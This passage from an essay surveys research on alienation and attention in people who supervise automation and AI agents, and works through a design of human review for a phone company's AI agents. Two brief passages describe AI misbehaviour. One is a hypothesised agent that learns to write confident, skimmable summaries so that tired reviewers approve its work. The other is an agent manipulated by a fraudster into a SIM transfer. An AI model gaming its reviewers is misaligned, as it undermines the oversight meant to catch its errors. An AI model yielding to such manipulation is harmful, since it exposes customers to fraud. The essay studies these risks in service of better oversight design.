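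The sociologist Melvin Seeman defined alienation in a way that questionnaires could measure. His *On the Meaning of Alienation* (1959) separates five meanings of the term, which the table applies to the night operator.

| Dimension | Meaning | On the night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | Expecting one's own actions to make no difference | The operator thinks the reactor will do the same whatever they do |
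| Meaninglessness | Understanding too little to predict what a choice will lead to | The operator cannot tell why the controller shut a valve |
| Normlessness | Expecting to have to break rules to reach a goal | The operator invents readings to finish the log on time |
| Isolation | Placing little value on what others prize | The operator does not care about the company's targets |
| Self-estrangement | Working only for rewards outside the work | The operator watches the clock and thinks about pay day |

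Meaninglessness in this sense is close to lacking a mental model of the machine, so knowing the machine better might reduce it. Self-estrangement is harder to reduce this way, because an operator can understand a plant thoroughly and still find it dull.

In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), Robert Blauner used four of the dimensions, leaving out normlessness, to study printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical workers. He concluded that alienation had grown as machines broke craft work into repetitive tasks, and that automation would reverse the trend. According to Knight's account of the argument in *Back to Work* (1980), the machinery in a continuous-process plant recombines the separate tasks, and the worker who used to perform one of them now supervises them all.

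Harry Braverman reached the opposite conclusion in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), arguing that automation divided work further, made it more routine and strengthened managers' control. Knight argues that sociologists in Blauner's tradition studied how workers felt without questioning how the workplace was organised, while Braverman examined the organisation but hardly considered how workers experienced it. Knight also faults Braverman for relying mainly on one researcher for his evidence about automation.

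The survey evidence gives Blauner some support. Shepard found less alienation among craftsmen and oil-refinery monitors than among assembly-line car workers, although the refinery differed from the car plants in more than its technology. Haddad and Senter (2017), in *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, analysed a survey of 1,455 employed Americans from 1972–73. They found that the type of technology had a moderate effect, weaker than the effects of workers' personal characteristics and circumstances. Automation's effect on alienation may also depend on the decade. Vallas (1988), in *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, found that jobs in the US communications industry became more demanding between 1950 and 1980, but that in later years the more automated workplaces gave workers less autonomy and required less thought.

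Alienation seems to depend more on what the job lets people do than on the equipment. In *Some determinants of work alienation*, Mottaz (1981) surveyed 1,313 employees in seven occupational groups and found that job conditions explained self-estrangement better than workers' backgrounds did. Lack of control and lack of meaning were especially important, and two refineries with identical equipment can differ greatly in both. But Mottaz relied on workers' own descriptions of their jobs, and an unhappy worker may describe the same job more negatively.

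Blauner and his critics were also making different comparisons. A refinery monitor may be much better off than someone who tightens the same bolt all day, but worse off than the operator who used to run the refinery by hand. The second comparison matters more for a company that is about to automate a skilled job. *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review in the magazine *Dissent*, also criticizes Blauner for coming close to treating alienation as a matter of job satisfaction, which people can get from good pay and pleasant colleagues.

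### Moving into the control room

Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard, observed this change at three pulp mills, where employers moved skilled workers from the mill floor into glass-walled control rooms (*In the Age of the Smart Machine*, 1988). At one bleach plant, the control room had two sets of automatic doors to keep out the fumes, and the inner set opened only after the outer set had closed. Zuboff saw men force the inner doors apart with their hands and squeeze through rather than wait.

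These workers had judged pulp by its feel and smell, but now had only numbers on a screen. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes Zuboff on their frustration, sense of lost control and "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a review of Zuboff's book, mentions operators who used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. One engineer explained that operators had to relate a dash on the screen to a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high.

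Zuboff did not think this outcome was inevitable. Computers that automate a process also record it, which she called "informating", and workers can use the record to learn things that manual work never showed them. Operators at one mill used the new data to replace their guesses about costs with exact figures. But operators who learn from the data may come to know more than their managers. Zuboff argued that managers protect their authority by emphasising automation and by using the data to check up on staff. The reviewer found this too psychological and thought she had neglected the ordinary pressure to make a profit. Either motive could explain what happened at the most advanced mill, where operators lost concentration so badly that they were ordered to write logs, even though they knew the computer made the logs unnecessary.

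In *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) interviewed papermakers at Frogmore Mill in England, where a machine built around 1895 ran until 2009. One, Jim Patterson, used to read a book on night shifts while he felt the turning reel for thin spots and corrected them without looking up. Another, Steve Fuller, said the satisfaction came from making a change and then seeing and feeling its effect on the paper. After the 1950s, manufacturers increasingly enclosed their machines, so papermakers could no longer touch the paper as it formed, though some people liked the new control rooms.

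Fuller nevertheless enjoyed starting up a computer-controlled newsprint machine in South Africa in 1985. He had watched its construction and knew where almost every pump and motor was. Patterson told Krebs about a crew who had trained only on a computer. One night their screen showed a thin spot developing, but nobody left the control room to look at the machine. They waited for an experienced papermaker to arrive with the day shift.

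These two stories come from men with a craft to defend, but they suggest that similar equipment can leave one crew comfortable and another helpless, depending on how well each knows the task and the machine. Task familiarity can also make the change more painful. Krebs found that senior papermakers often resisted the new instruments because they threatened their skill and standing, while juniors adapted more easily.

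Loss of skill may also explain the night-shift switch to manual control that Bainbridge reported. She describes the operators' job under automatic control as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to develop the abilities the responsibility requires. She adds that deskilled workers may insist on high pay as the last symbol of their former status. She gives no figures for this plant, and the operators may have switched to manual control just to stay awake.

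In 1979, Ekkers and colleagues asked operators about their feeling of achievement, as well as their stress and health. According to Bainbridge's summary, operators felt more achievement when the process was easy to control, the interface was well designed and the work included a rich pattern of activities. Control through good automatic systems also counted as easy control, so operators may not need to run the process by hand to feel that they achieve something. The study found only correlations. Operators who feel successful may rate their controls more generously, and a well-run plant may provide both good interfaces and other reasons to be proud of the work.

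### A formula for motivating jobs

The psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham tried to predict from a job's features whether people would find it motivating. In their job characteristics model, which they tested in *Motivation through the Design of Work* (1976), workers rate five features of their job from 1 to 7. The right-hand column gives invented ratings for the night operator.

| Feature | What it measures | Rating |
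|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | How many different skills the job uses | 3 |
| Task identity | Whether the person completes a whole piece of work | 3 |
| Task significance | How much the work matters to other people | 6 |
| Autonomy | How freely the person decides what to do and when | 3 |
| Feedback | How clearly the work shows the person how well they are doing | 2 |

In the model, the first three features make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback tells them what the result was. Hackman and Oldham combined them in one score:

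motivating potential = ((variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3) × autonomy × feedback

The night operator's job scores 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, on a scale that runs from 1 to 343. Raising feedback from 2 to 5 would bring it to 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, while raising autonomy from 3 to 6 instead would bring it to 4 × 6 × 2 = 48. A campaign that raised significance from 6 to 7 by persuading operators that their work is vital would bring it only to 26.

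The model's feedback is mainly performance feedback, so supervisors could get excellent information about the reactor and still score 2.

Multiplying the ratings makes the improvement in feedback look like a 150 per cent gain. If the plant added the five ratings instead, the total would rise from 17 to 20, or 18 per cent. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987), a meta-analysis of nearly 200 studies, found that adding predicted people's reactions better than multiplying. One likely reason is that multiplying magnifies mistakes in the ratings. An operator who marks feedback as 3 when it should be 2 raises the product by half, from 24 to 36, but the sum by only one point.

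Feedback still matters under the simpler rule, but there is less reason to think that low feedback cancels out everything else in a job. In *Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features* (2007), Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson combined 259 studies covering about 220,000 workers. They found that these work design features were strongly associated with satisfaction and motivation, and more weakly with performance. A company that improved the night operator's job could therefore be more confident that the operator would be happier than that they would perform better.

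### The feeling of being in control

Experiments can more directly measure one part of alienation, a weakened sense of agency. The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. People tend to underestimate the delay between a deliberate action and its effect, and many researchers take a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic, with more of the work automated in some conditions than in others. They then estimated the delay between a button press and its result. Their estimates lengthened as automation increased, which the researchers interpreted as a gradual loss of agency.

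Researchers dispute what this measure shows. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues found that people who only watched a virtual hand press a button shortened their estimates of the delay about as much as people who pressed it themselves. The estimates may reflect only how closely people connect a cause with its effect. If so, Berberian and colleagues found that automation weakens this connection. This weakening is plausibly part of feeling detached, but it does not show that supervisors feel powerless.

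Telling supervisors what the machine is about to do may restore some of their feeling of control. *Agency Modulates Interactions with Automation Technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with an aircraft supervision task in which some participants received messages about what the system would do next. These participants accepted the system more readily and performed better. The sessions were too short to show whether such messages would keep a supervisor engaged for years. A designer could also increase this feeling without giving the supervisor any control, for example by adding an "accept" button for actions that the machine would take anyway.

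### Motivation and ownership among people who use AI

Recent studies of AI mostly concern people who use it to produce something, which is related to supervision but leaves them more to do. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Some participants did a writing or brainstorming task with AI and then a different task alone. After the switch, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by about 20 per cent, but they felt more in control. A supervisor who takes over from automation goes through a similar change, and may regain control but find the task tedious.

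AI help can also weaken people's connection to what they produce. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also reported less ownership of their essays. The essays had no consequences for the writers, who might have read more carefully if they had been putting their names to something important.

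Overseeing AI can be tiring rather than boring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 US workers, found that those who had to oversee AI closely reported more mental effort and fatigue. This fits the research on vigilance. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot separate the effect of oversight from that of already having a demanding job.

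People differ in what they miss when their work is automated. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53. Some discovered that they cared about what their code achieved and were happy to let an AI agent write it. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, felt that an era had ended because being good at programming was central to what made the job satisfying. Anthropic sells the agent and its staff chose to work there, so other programmers may be less enthusiastic. But the division resembles the one among the papermakers, some of whom valued the paper while others valued their skill in making it.

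### Responsibility without control

Supervisors can lose control of a task but remain responsible for it. In *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) state that to carry responsibility, a person needs enough knowledge and skill to interpret the situation and act on it, and enough authority to do so. A reactor operator who cannot tell when to override the controller, or is not allowed to, would not meet these requirements.

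Martin and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Officials attributed the shooting mainly to human failure. Martin and colleagues object that this explanation ignores instruments too complex for the people in charge to cope with under stress.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator commonly takes the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the reputation of the technology and its makers.

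A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to address their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

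Elish's argument holds even if the driver was partly to blame. A driver who was watching the road could probably have braked, so this driver had more control than many of the operators Elish describes. But Uber chose to assign one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, and the criminal case dealt only with that person.

People also seem inclined to judge this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described hypothetical fatal crashes to members of the public. When only the human driver or only the machine made a mistake, people mostly blamed the one that made it. When both did, people blamed the human more.

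A supervisor can be formally responsible for a system without feeling responsible for it, and Sheridan lists abandoning responsibility as part of alienation. A reactor operator who expects to be blamed whatever happens might concentrate on having a signed record for every step, which protects the operator but doesn't make the reactor safer.

### Whether alienation causes poor supervision

A boring, powerless job could make supervisors feel alienated and, separately, make them miss faults. In that case, reducing their alienation would not improve their supervision. Missed faults could also cause alienation, if supervisors who keep missing them conclude that they are useless. To show that alienation itself does harm, researchers have to change how supervisors feel about the work without changing the work itself.

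The best evidence of this kind concerns felt responsibility. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This comparison cannot show that feeling accountable caused the difference, because more careful pilots may also feel more accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated the test with students and found that holding them accountable for overall performance or accuracy did reduce errors. Perhaps this didn't work with the pilots because they already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them.

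A sense of purpose can also affect how hard people work. For *The Significance of Task Significance* (2008), Adam Grant had some lifeguards read stories about other lifeguards saving swimmers, while others read about how the job could benefit them personally. Those who read about rescues later worked more hours, and their managers rated them as more helpful. Lifeguards, like many supervisors of automated systems, spend their shifts watching for something that rarely happens, but Grant did not measure whether they noticed swimmers in trouble sooner.

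Alienation can lead to behavior other than too little checking, which a manager who looks only for inattention would miss. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank analyst who distrusted the computer so much that she repeated its calculations by hand and took almost twice as long to finish a report. Bill collectors who had lost control of their work to another system entered fictitious results to keep up with it. Printers at a newspaper enjoyed breakdowns and looked for ways to expose the equipment's faults.

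There is also reason to doubt that alienation at work affects everything a person does. Seeman (1967), in *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, studied working men in a Swedish community and found little sign that those with unrewarding jobs were more hostile to other groups, less involved in politics or more inclined to feel powerless in general. Checking a machine is much closer to the job than voting is, but we still shouldn't assume that alienation affects it just because the link sounds natural.

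A project at the Hunsfos pulp mill in Norway is the nearest thing to a workplace test of familiarity and feedback. Employers and unions sponsored it to reduce alienation without giving up economic growth. Engelstad (1969), in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*, found that operators each kept to one part of the process and had little reason to learn about the rest. One had discovered that a particular boiler was especially good for a certain kind of wood, but told no one. Laboratory staff tested the cleanliness of the pulp about an hour after screening of a batch began, but sent the result to a foreman who was often out of his office, so the operator who could have corrected the process heard about it late.

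The researchers planned to train operators in one another's jobs, install telephones and put measurements where everyone could see them. The mill also introduced a small group bonus for quality. The average weekly bonus rose from an index of 100 in the first half-year to 145 in the second, then settled at 124. The boiler operators, who had been cooking the wood too long, now left more of the work to the bleaching operators. Engelstad argues that such changes make sense only if the men had begun to think about the whole department.

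The gain is hard to attribute to training or feedback because the mill changed both, as well as the bonus and some of the bleaching equipment. Unusually variable timber early in 1966 may have lowered the starting figure, and the project had no comparison department. The index measures pulp quality, which can improve without the operators feeling better about their jobs. The senior operators were already fairly satisfied before the project and had privileges to protect.

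The evidence that feedback helps supervisors feel in control is therefore moderate, since Le Goff and colleagues' short experiments agree with what operators told Ekkers and colleagues. The evidence that it reduces alienation built up over years is weak, and the evidence that familiarity helps is weaker still. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in their own ability to do a task reported thinking more critically about the AI's output, while those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically. This is consistent with the idea that knowing a task keeps people engaged, but confidence is a poor substitute for measured skill, and engagement may be what makes people skilled. To settle the matter, an employer would have to give hands-on practice to some supervisors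 chosen at random, then ask all the supervisors a year later how they felt about the job.

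## Designing an oversight role that a person can perform

An employer who needs supervisors now cannot wait for that experiment, but the findings so far suggest an order in which to design the job. The designer in Bainbridge's paper automated whatever he could and left the operator the rest. A better procedure starts with the failures that the supervisor is there to catch:

1. List the failures. "Mistakes by the agent" is too vague to test, but "a refund larger than the customer's payment" is specific enough.
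2. For each failure, ask whether the supervisor can see it, understand it and correct it in the time available.
3. Where any answer is no, automate the check, redesign the process or take the task away from the machine.
4. For the failures that remain, decide how many cases each person handles and what practice, feedback, authority and rest they get.
5. Decide what share of failures supervisors have to catch, then test them with known failures.

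The second step is hard because the three answers multiply. A supervisor who sees 90 per cent of failures, understands 80 per cent of those and corrects 90 per cent of those in time will correct about 65 per cent of all failures.

### Reviewing changes to customer accounts

Suppose a mobile phone company uses AI agents to change customer accounts. They make 10,000 changes a day, and 1 per cent are wrong. The company plans to have a person approve every change, splitting the work among five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on it. That leaves 10.8 seconds per change. A proper review takes two minutes, because the reviewer has to read the customer's messages and compare them with the account. Reviewing every change properly would take 333 hours a day, which would require 56 reviewers.

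The company therefore goes through the failures one by one.

| Failure | Can a reviewer see it? | Understand it? | Correct it in time? | What the company changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund exceeds the customer's payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software blocks it, since comparing two numbers takes no judgement |
| The agent enters a wrong address | Only by rereading the messages | Yes | Yes | The customer gets a text and can undo the change |
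| The agent cancels a contract when the customer only asked about the fee | Only if the screen shows the customer's words | Yes | Only before the cancellation takes effect | The screen shows the messages, and cancellations wait for approval |
| A fraudster persuades the agent to move someone's number to a new SIM card | No, the messages look genuine | No | No, the fraudster can receive the victim's bank codes within minutes | Shop staff check identity and move the number |
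| The agent misapplies a new policy to thousands of accounts | Not from a single case | Yes, once someone adds up the cases | Yes, if someone can pause the agent | Software counts outcomes and reports sudden changes |

Most changes then no longer need a reviewer.

| Type of change | Per day | Wrong | Who handles it after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and price plans | 8,000 | 40 | The agent, with an undo option for the customer |
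| Refunds | 1,450 | 29 | The agent, but reviewers approve the 200 largest, 12 of them wrong |
| Cancellations | 500 | 30 | The agent proposes 400, 24 of them wrong, and reviewers handle 100 by hand |
| Number transfers | 50 | 1 | Shop staff |

Reviewers now see 600 proposals a day, and 6 per cent of them are wrong. Because errors are more common than before, a sensible reviewer needs less evidence to report one. By the rule for rare signals given earlier, the evidence has to favour an error by about 16 to 1, down from 99 to 1.

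A review is worth its cost if:

*phL* > (1 − *p*)*fC* + *r*

Here *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss when a wrong one goes through. The reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the correct proposals, each at a cost *C*, and every review costs *r*. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors and reject 5 per cent of correct proposals, each wrong rejection costs $5, and each review takes two minutes, which costs $1. Reviewing the 600 proposals is then worthwhile if the average error costs more than about $26. For addresses and price plans, where only 0.5 per cent of changes are wrong, an error would have to cost more than $312, so the undo option is a better use of the company's money.

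The 600 reviews take 20 hours a day. Handling 100 cancellations by hand, at six minutes each, takes another 10. Seven reviewers with six hours each would be busy about 71 per cent of the time, which leaves time to absorb the bursts that lengthen queues. The company needs two more people than it planned, but 49 fewer than reviewing everything would require.

The remaining settings follow from the earlier findings. Each reviewer handles about 14 cancellations a day without seeing a proposal from the agent, which maintains the knowledge they need to judge its proposals. Each reviewer also gets two planted errors a day, so after four weeks their private score is based on 40 tests. Any reviewer can reject a proposal, or pause all cancellations, without asking a manager. Reviewers switch between reviewing and casework about every half-hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit was for displays on which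 very little happens, so the company should treat this interval as a starting point and check whether reviewers catch fewer errors later in a reviewing stretch.

Finally, the company decides that no more than 10 of the 36 wrong proposals may go through each day, so reviewers have to catch at least 72 per cent. If they catch only half in a trial, the company could add a second reviewer to each case. Two people who each catch half the errors would together catch 75 per cent if their misses were unrelated. In practice they would catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone and each reviewer may rely on the other. The second review would also add 20 hours of work a day.

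### Returning a task to manual control

Flight simulation experiments give some support for having the reviewers do casework every day. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested participants over 90 minutes, using the same three tasks as the 1993 complacency experiments. Some participants took over the engine gauges from the automatic routine for ten minutes in the middle, then handed them back. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the malfunctions that the routine missed than participants who had never taken over.

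*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, reports an early version of the experiment with 18 people who were not pilots. They detected about 35 per cent of automation malfunctions before a period of manual control. Those who took over during that period detected about 62 per cent afterwards. Experienced pilots also improved. The benefit faded over the next half-hour or so, but in a further experiment a second manual period helped to sustain it.

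The cause of the improvement is less clear. Ten minutes at the gauges gave people practice, reminded them how often malfunctions occurred and broke up a monotonous session. None of the comparison groups had a different kind of interruption, so the experiments can't separate these explanations. Malfunctions occurred 16 times every ten minutes in the experiments, but a plant operator who takes over for that long would probably see none, and so might gain less.

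Later research has not always replicated the effect. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) tested 60 people on old and new versions of the simulation and found no significant benefit from a manual period. They could have missed a moderate effect because they divided the participants among five groups, but the early figures now look optimistic.

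Switching too often may do harm. In one of the Navy experiments, participants could automate the steering for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes. In preliminary results, performance was worse with more switches, though the effect was smaller when people chose when to switch. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no lasting harm when 18 people alternated between manual and automated periods of ten minutes. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied 12 professional pilots and concluded that the drawbacks of each handover make repeated switching a problem in the long term. An employer would be safer with a few long manual periods than with many short ones.

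Manual periods are one form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during use. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a modest improvement in safety measures such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), which means that a typical person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62 per cent of people without it. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline. The argument that manual periods preserve skill therefore relies on what researchers know about practice in general.

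A designer can also keep supervisors active by having the machine do less of each case. In a simulation of air traffic control, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*) found that people with less automation were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. The phone company could apply this by asking reviewers to decide on a cancellation before showing them the agent's decision.

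### What researchers recommend

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019), a survey from Delft University of Technology, sorts such proposals into six approaches. The team searched for research on keeping attention or engagement in supervisory control and selected 34 publications, most of them about machines other than cars. Three team members independently labelled each publication's main recommendation and any others. The table counts a publication under every approach that at least one of the three chose first or second, so most publications appear more than once.

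| Approach | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Build cars that people drive or cars that need no driver, and nothing in between | 2 (6%) |
| Reduce the amount of supervising | Return control to the person at intervals | 20 (59%) |
| Change how the role feels | Let the driver steer while automation works in the background | 6 (18%) |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | Award points for good driving | 15 (44%) |
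| Support the supervisor's thinking | Show the automation's status and limits | 30 (88%) |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Show those limits in relation to the traffic ahead | 23 (68%) |

These figures show what researchers recommend, which can differ from what works. The categories are also loose, and all three raters chose the same main recommendation for only 6 of the 34 publications, though chance would produce fewer. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that a search for ways to keep operators attentive during supervisory control will find few papers that propose abolishing it.

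In a 2014 driving simulation by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away from the road. Predictability evidently helped, which is a reason to publish the reviewers' casework schedule in advance rather than impose casework on anyone who seems inattentive.

Norman suggested in 2007 that designers could make a car feel less stable than it is so that drivers pay more attention. He drew on road schemes that remove markings and signs to make people look out for one another. Cabrall and colleagues note that this may count as deception. It would also mislead supervisors about what the machine can do, which they need to know to decide whether to step in.

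### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In their 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, claiming that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". In the loop they describe, a person who mostly approves an agent's work has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and build knowledge. Their judgement weakens, so they approve more without scrutiny. If the developer trains the agent on approvals as a sign of success, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that a tired person will approve, which makes the next review harder.

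Each link is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on studies of people who used AI to write, study or program, few of which measured how well anyone could oversee an agent. They present the final link, through training, as a potential failure and don't report an experiment that follows it from start to finish. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies also had conflicting results on whether even unaided performance declines. The slogan is best read as a hypothesis, but employers have good reason to take precautions in case it is true.

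They list six groups of remedies. The table gives examples and shows which remedies researchers have tested and which have only been proposed so far.

| Group | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Tested on other AI-assisted decisions, with early signs that it reduces overreliance but that users like it less |
| Decision design | Agents act alone within set limits, and reviewers see related actions together | Mainly proposed; tests of clearer displays had mixed results |
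| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors | Tested as a measure of detection, but not shown to make reviewers better |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Software looks for shorter reviews or fewer requests for information | Proposed |
| Training | Regular work without AI | Manual periods improved detection in some laboratory tests; long-term benefit unknown |
| Scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts | Inferred from research on vigilance and manual periods |
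| Role design | Nobody reviews work that they benefit from approving | Proposed, from reasoning about incentives |

Unlike advice to "stay alert", breaks, rotation and role separation work even if the reviewer doesn't notice their judgement slipping. Role separation is easy at the phone company, which can keep reviewers out of the team whose bonus depends on how fast the agents close cases. It is much harder for a programmer who uses a coding agent, because the same person wants the code finished and approves each step. Separating those roles takes a second person.

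Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. Managers could use the data to judge staff, and reviewers could learn to score well without reviewing carefully. For example, a reviewer who knows that software flags quick approvals can wait a minute before approving.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second point is stronger, because people do learn to supervise moving processes, but only if the process stays recognisable for long enough. Experienced users of Claude Code have changed how they supervise it, so some adaptation is happening, but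 nobody has shown that it makes them better at catching errors.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and several of the measures they propose are tools. But they argue that an explanation can mislead, and that an interface can't correct for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. The web-agent experiment described earlier supports the first point, since people who missed an error were more confident with the improved display.

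The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers learn to align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while companies are already using agents. They also doubt that training on human preferences will be enough, because people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when these encourage overreliance. These are good reasons to oversee present systems, but they don't show that people will always be needed. Their point that users' needs can conflict will probably remain true for longer. Even a well-aligned agent may have to choose between two customers who share an account and want different things.

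### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

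Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article sets no limit on a reviewer's caseload or shift length, and no minimum amount of practice.

Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The phone company's agents would probably fall outside these rules if they only changed addresses, paid refunds and cancelled contracts.

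US rules for nuclear power stations are much more specific. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator's direction before returning. An inspector can check this by counting shifts, which is easier than judging whether an account reviewer's training was "necessary". But an operator could spend every shift watching automatic systems, so the regulator also requires operators to pass an operating test every year.

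Article 14 goes further than a shift count because it concerns what the overseer can do. But Mitchell and colleagues object that governance rules list the abilities overseers need and rarely address whether anyone could realistically exercise them at each decision. One such ability is awareness of automation bias. In the Berlin experiment with missed alarms, most people who received only a warning about the aid still missed the first fault it failed to flag. A training slide about the bias could therefore satisfy a company's lawyers while changing very little about how its operators work.

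Rules can even reward nominal oversight, in which a person is officially in charge but has no real influence. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to the EU's data protection law, which gives people certain rights only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. A company may therefore escape the corresponding duties by adding a person. The UK regulator says that human input has to be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that companies and researchers rarely explain how they achieve this. A policy document that mentioned five reviewers would look reassuring, but customers would have no way of knowing that the reviewers had only 10.8 seconds per change.

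Wilson and colleagues also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed government algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, promise that staff will check it, and then blame them when it fails.

### When to abolish the role

Some researchers conclude that certain supervisory roles should not exist. Banks and colleagues watched people use Tesla's Autopilot on public roads in a 2018 study that Cabrall and colleagues describe. They saw signs of complacency and overtrust, and argued that a person should either drive or have no part in controlling the car. Ford and Waymo had already decided to skip systems that need a driver's constant supervision.

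Wilson and colleagues cite similar evidence from other kinds of decisions. In a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than either alone when the person was better. If a company's AI is more accurate than its reviewers, the reviewers may overrule it when it is right.

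The phone company could reach that point even if its reviewers did not change. If the agent improved until only 0.5 per cent of its proposals were wrong, the average error would have to cost $312, rather than $26, for the reviews to be worthwhile. The reviewers would catch two or three errors a day and wrongly reject about 30 correct proposals. They would probably become less likely to notice the remaining errors, so the average error would have to cost even more than $312.

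These arguments for removing the supervisor have limits. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the human-AI combination with whichever partner performed better alone, and a company may not know in advance which that is, particularly for unusual cases. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a reviewer whose purpose is to prevent one very serious mistake. And automated systems still fail when nobody supervises them. Waymo's cars have no driver watching the road, but the company still needs staff to respond to the cars' requests for help and retrieve the ones that get stuck. Abolishing one oversight role can create another that is smaller and easier to perform, or one that nobody has planned for.

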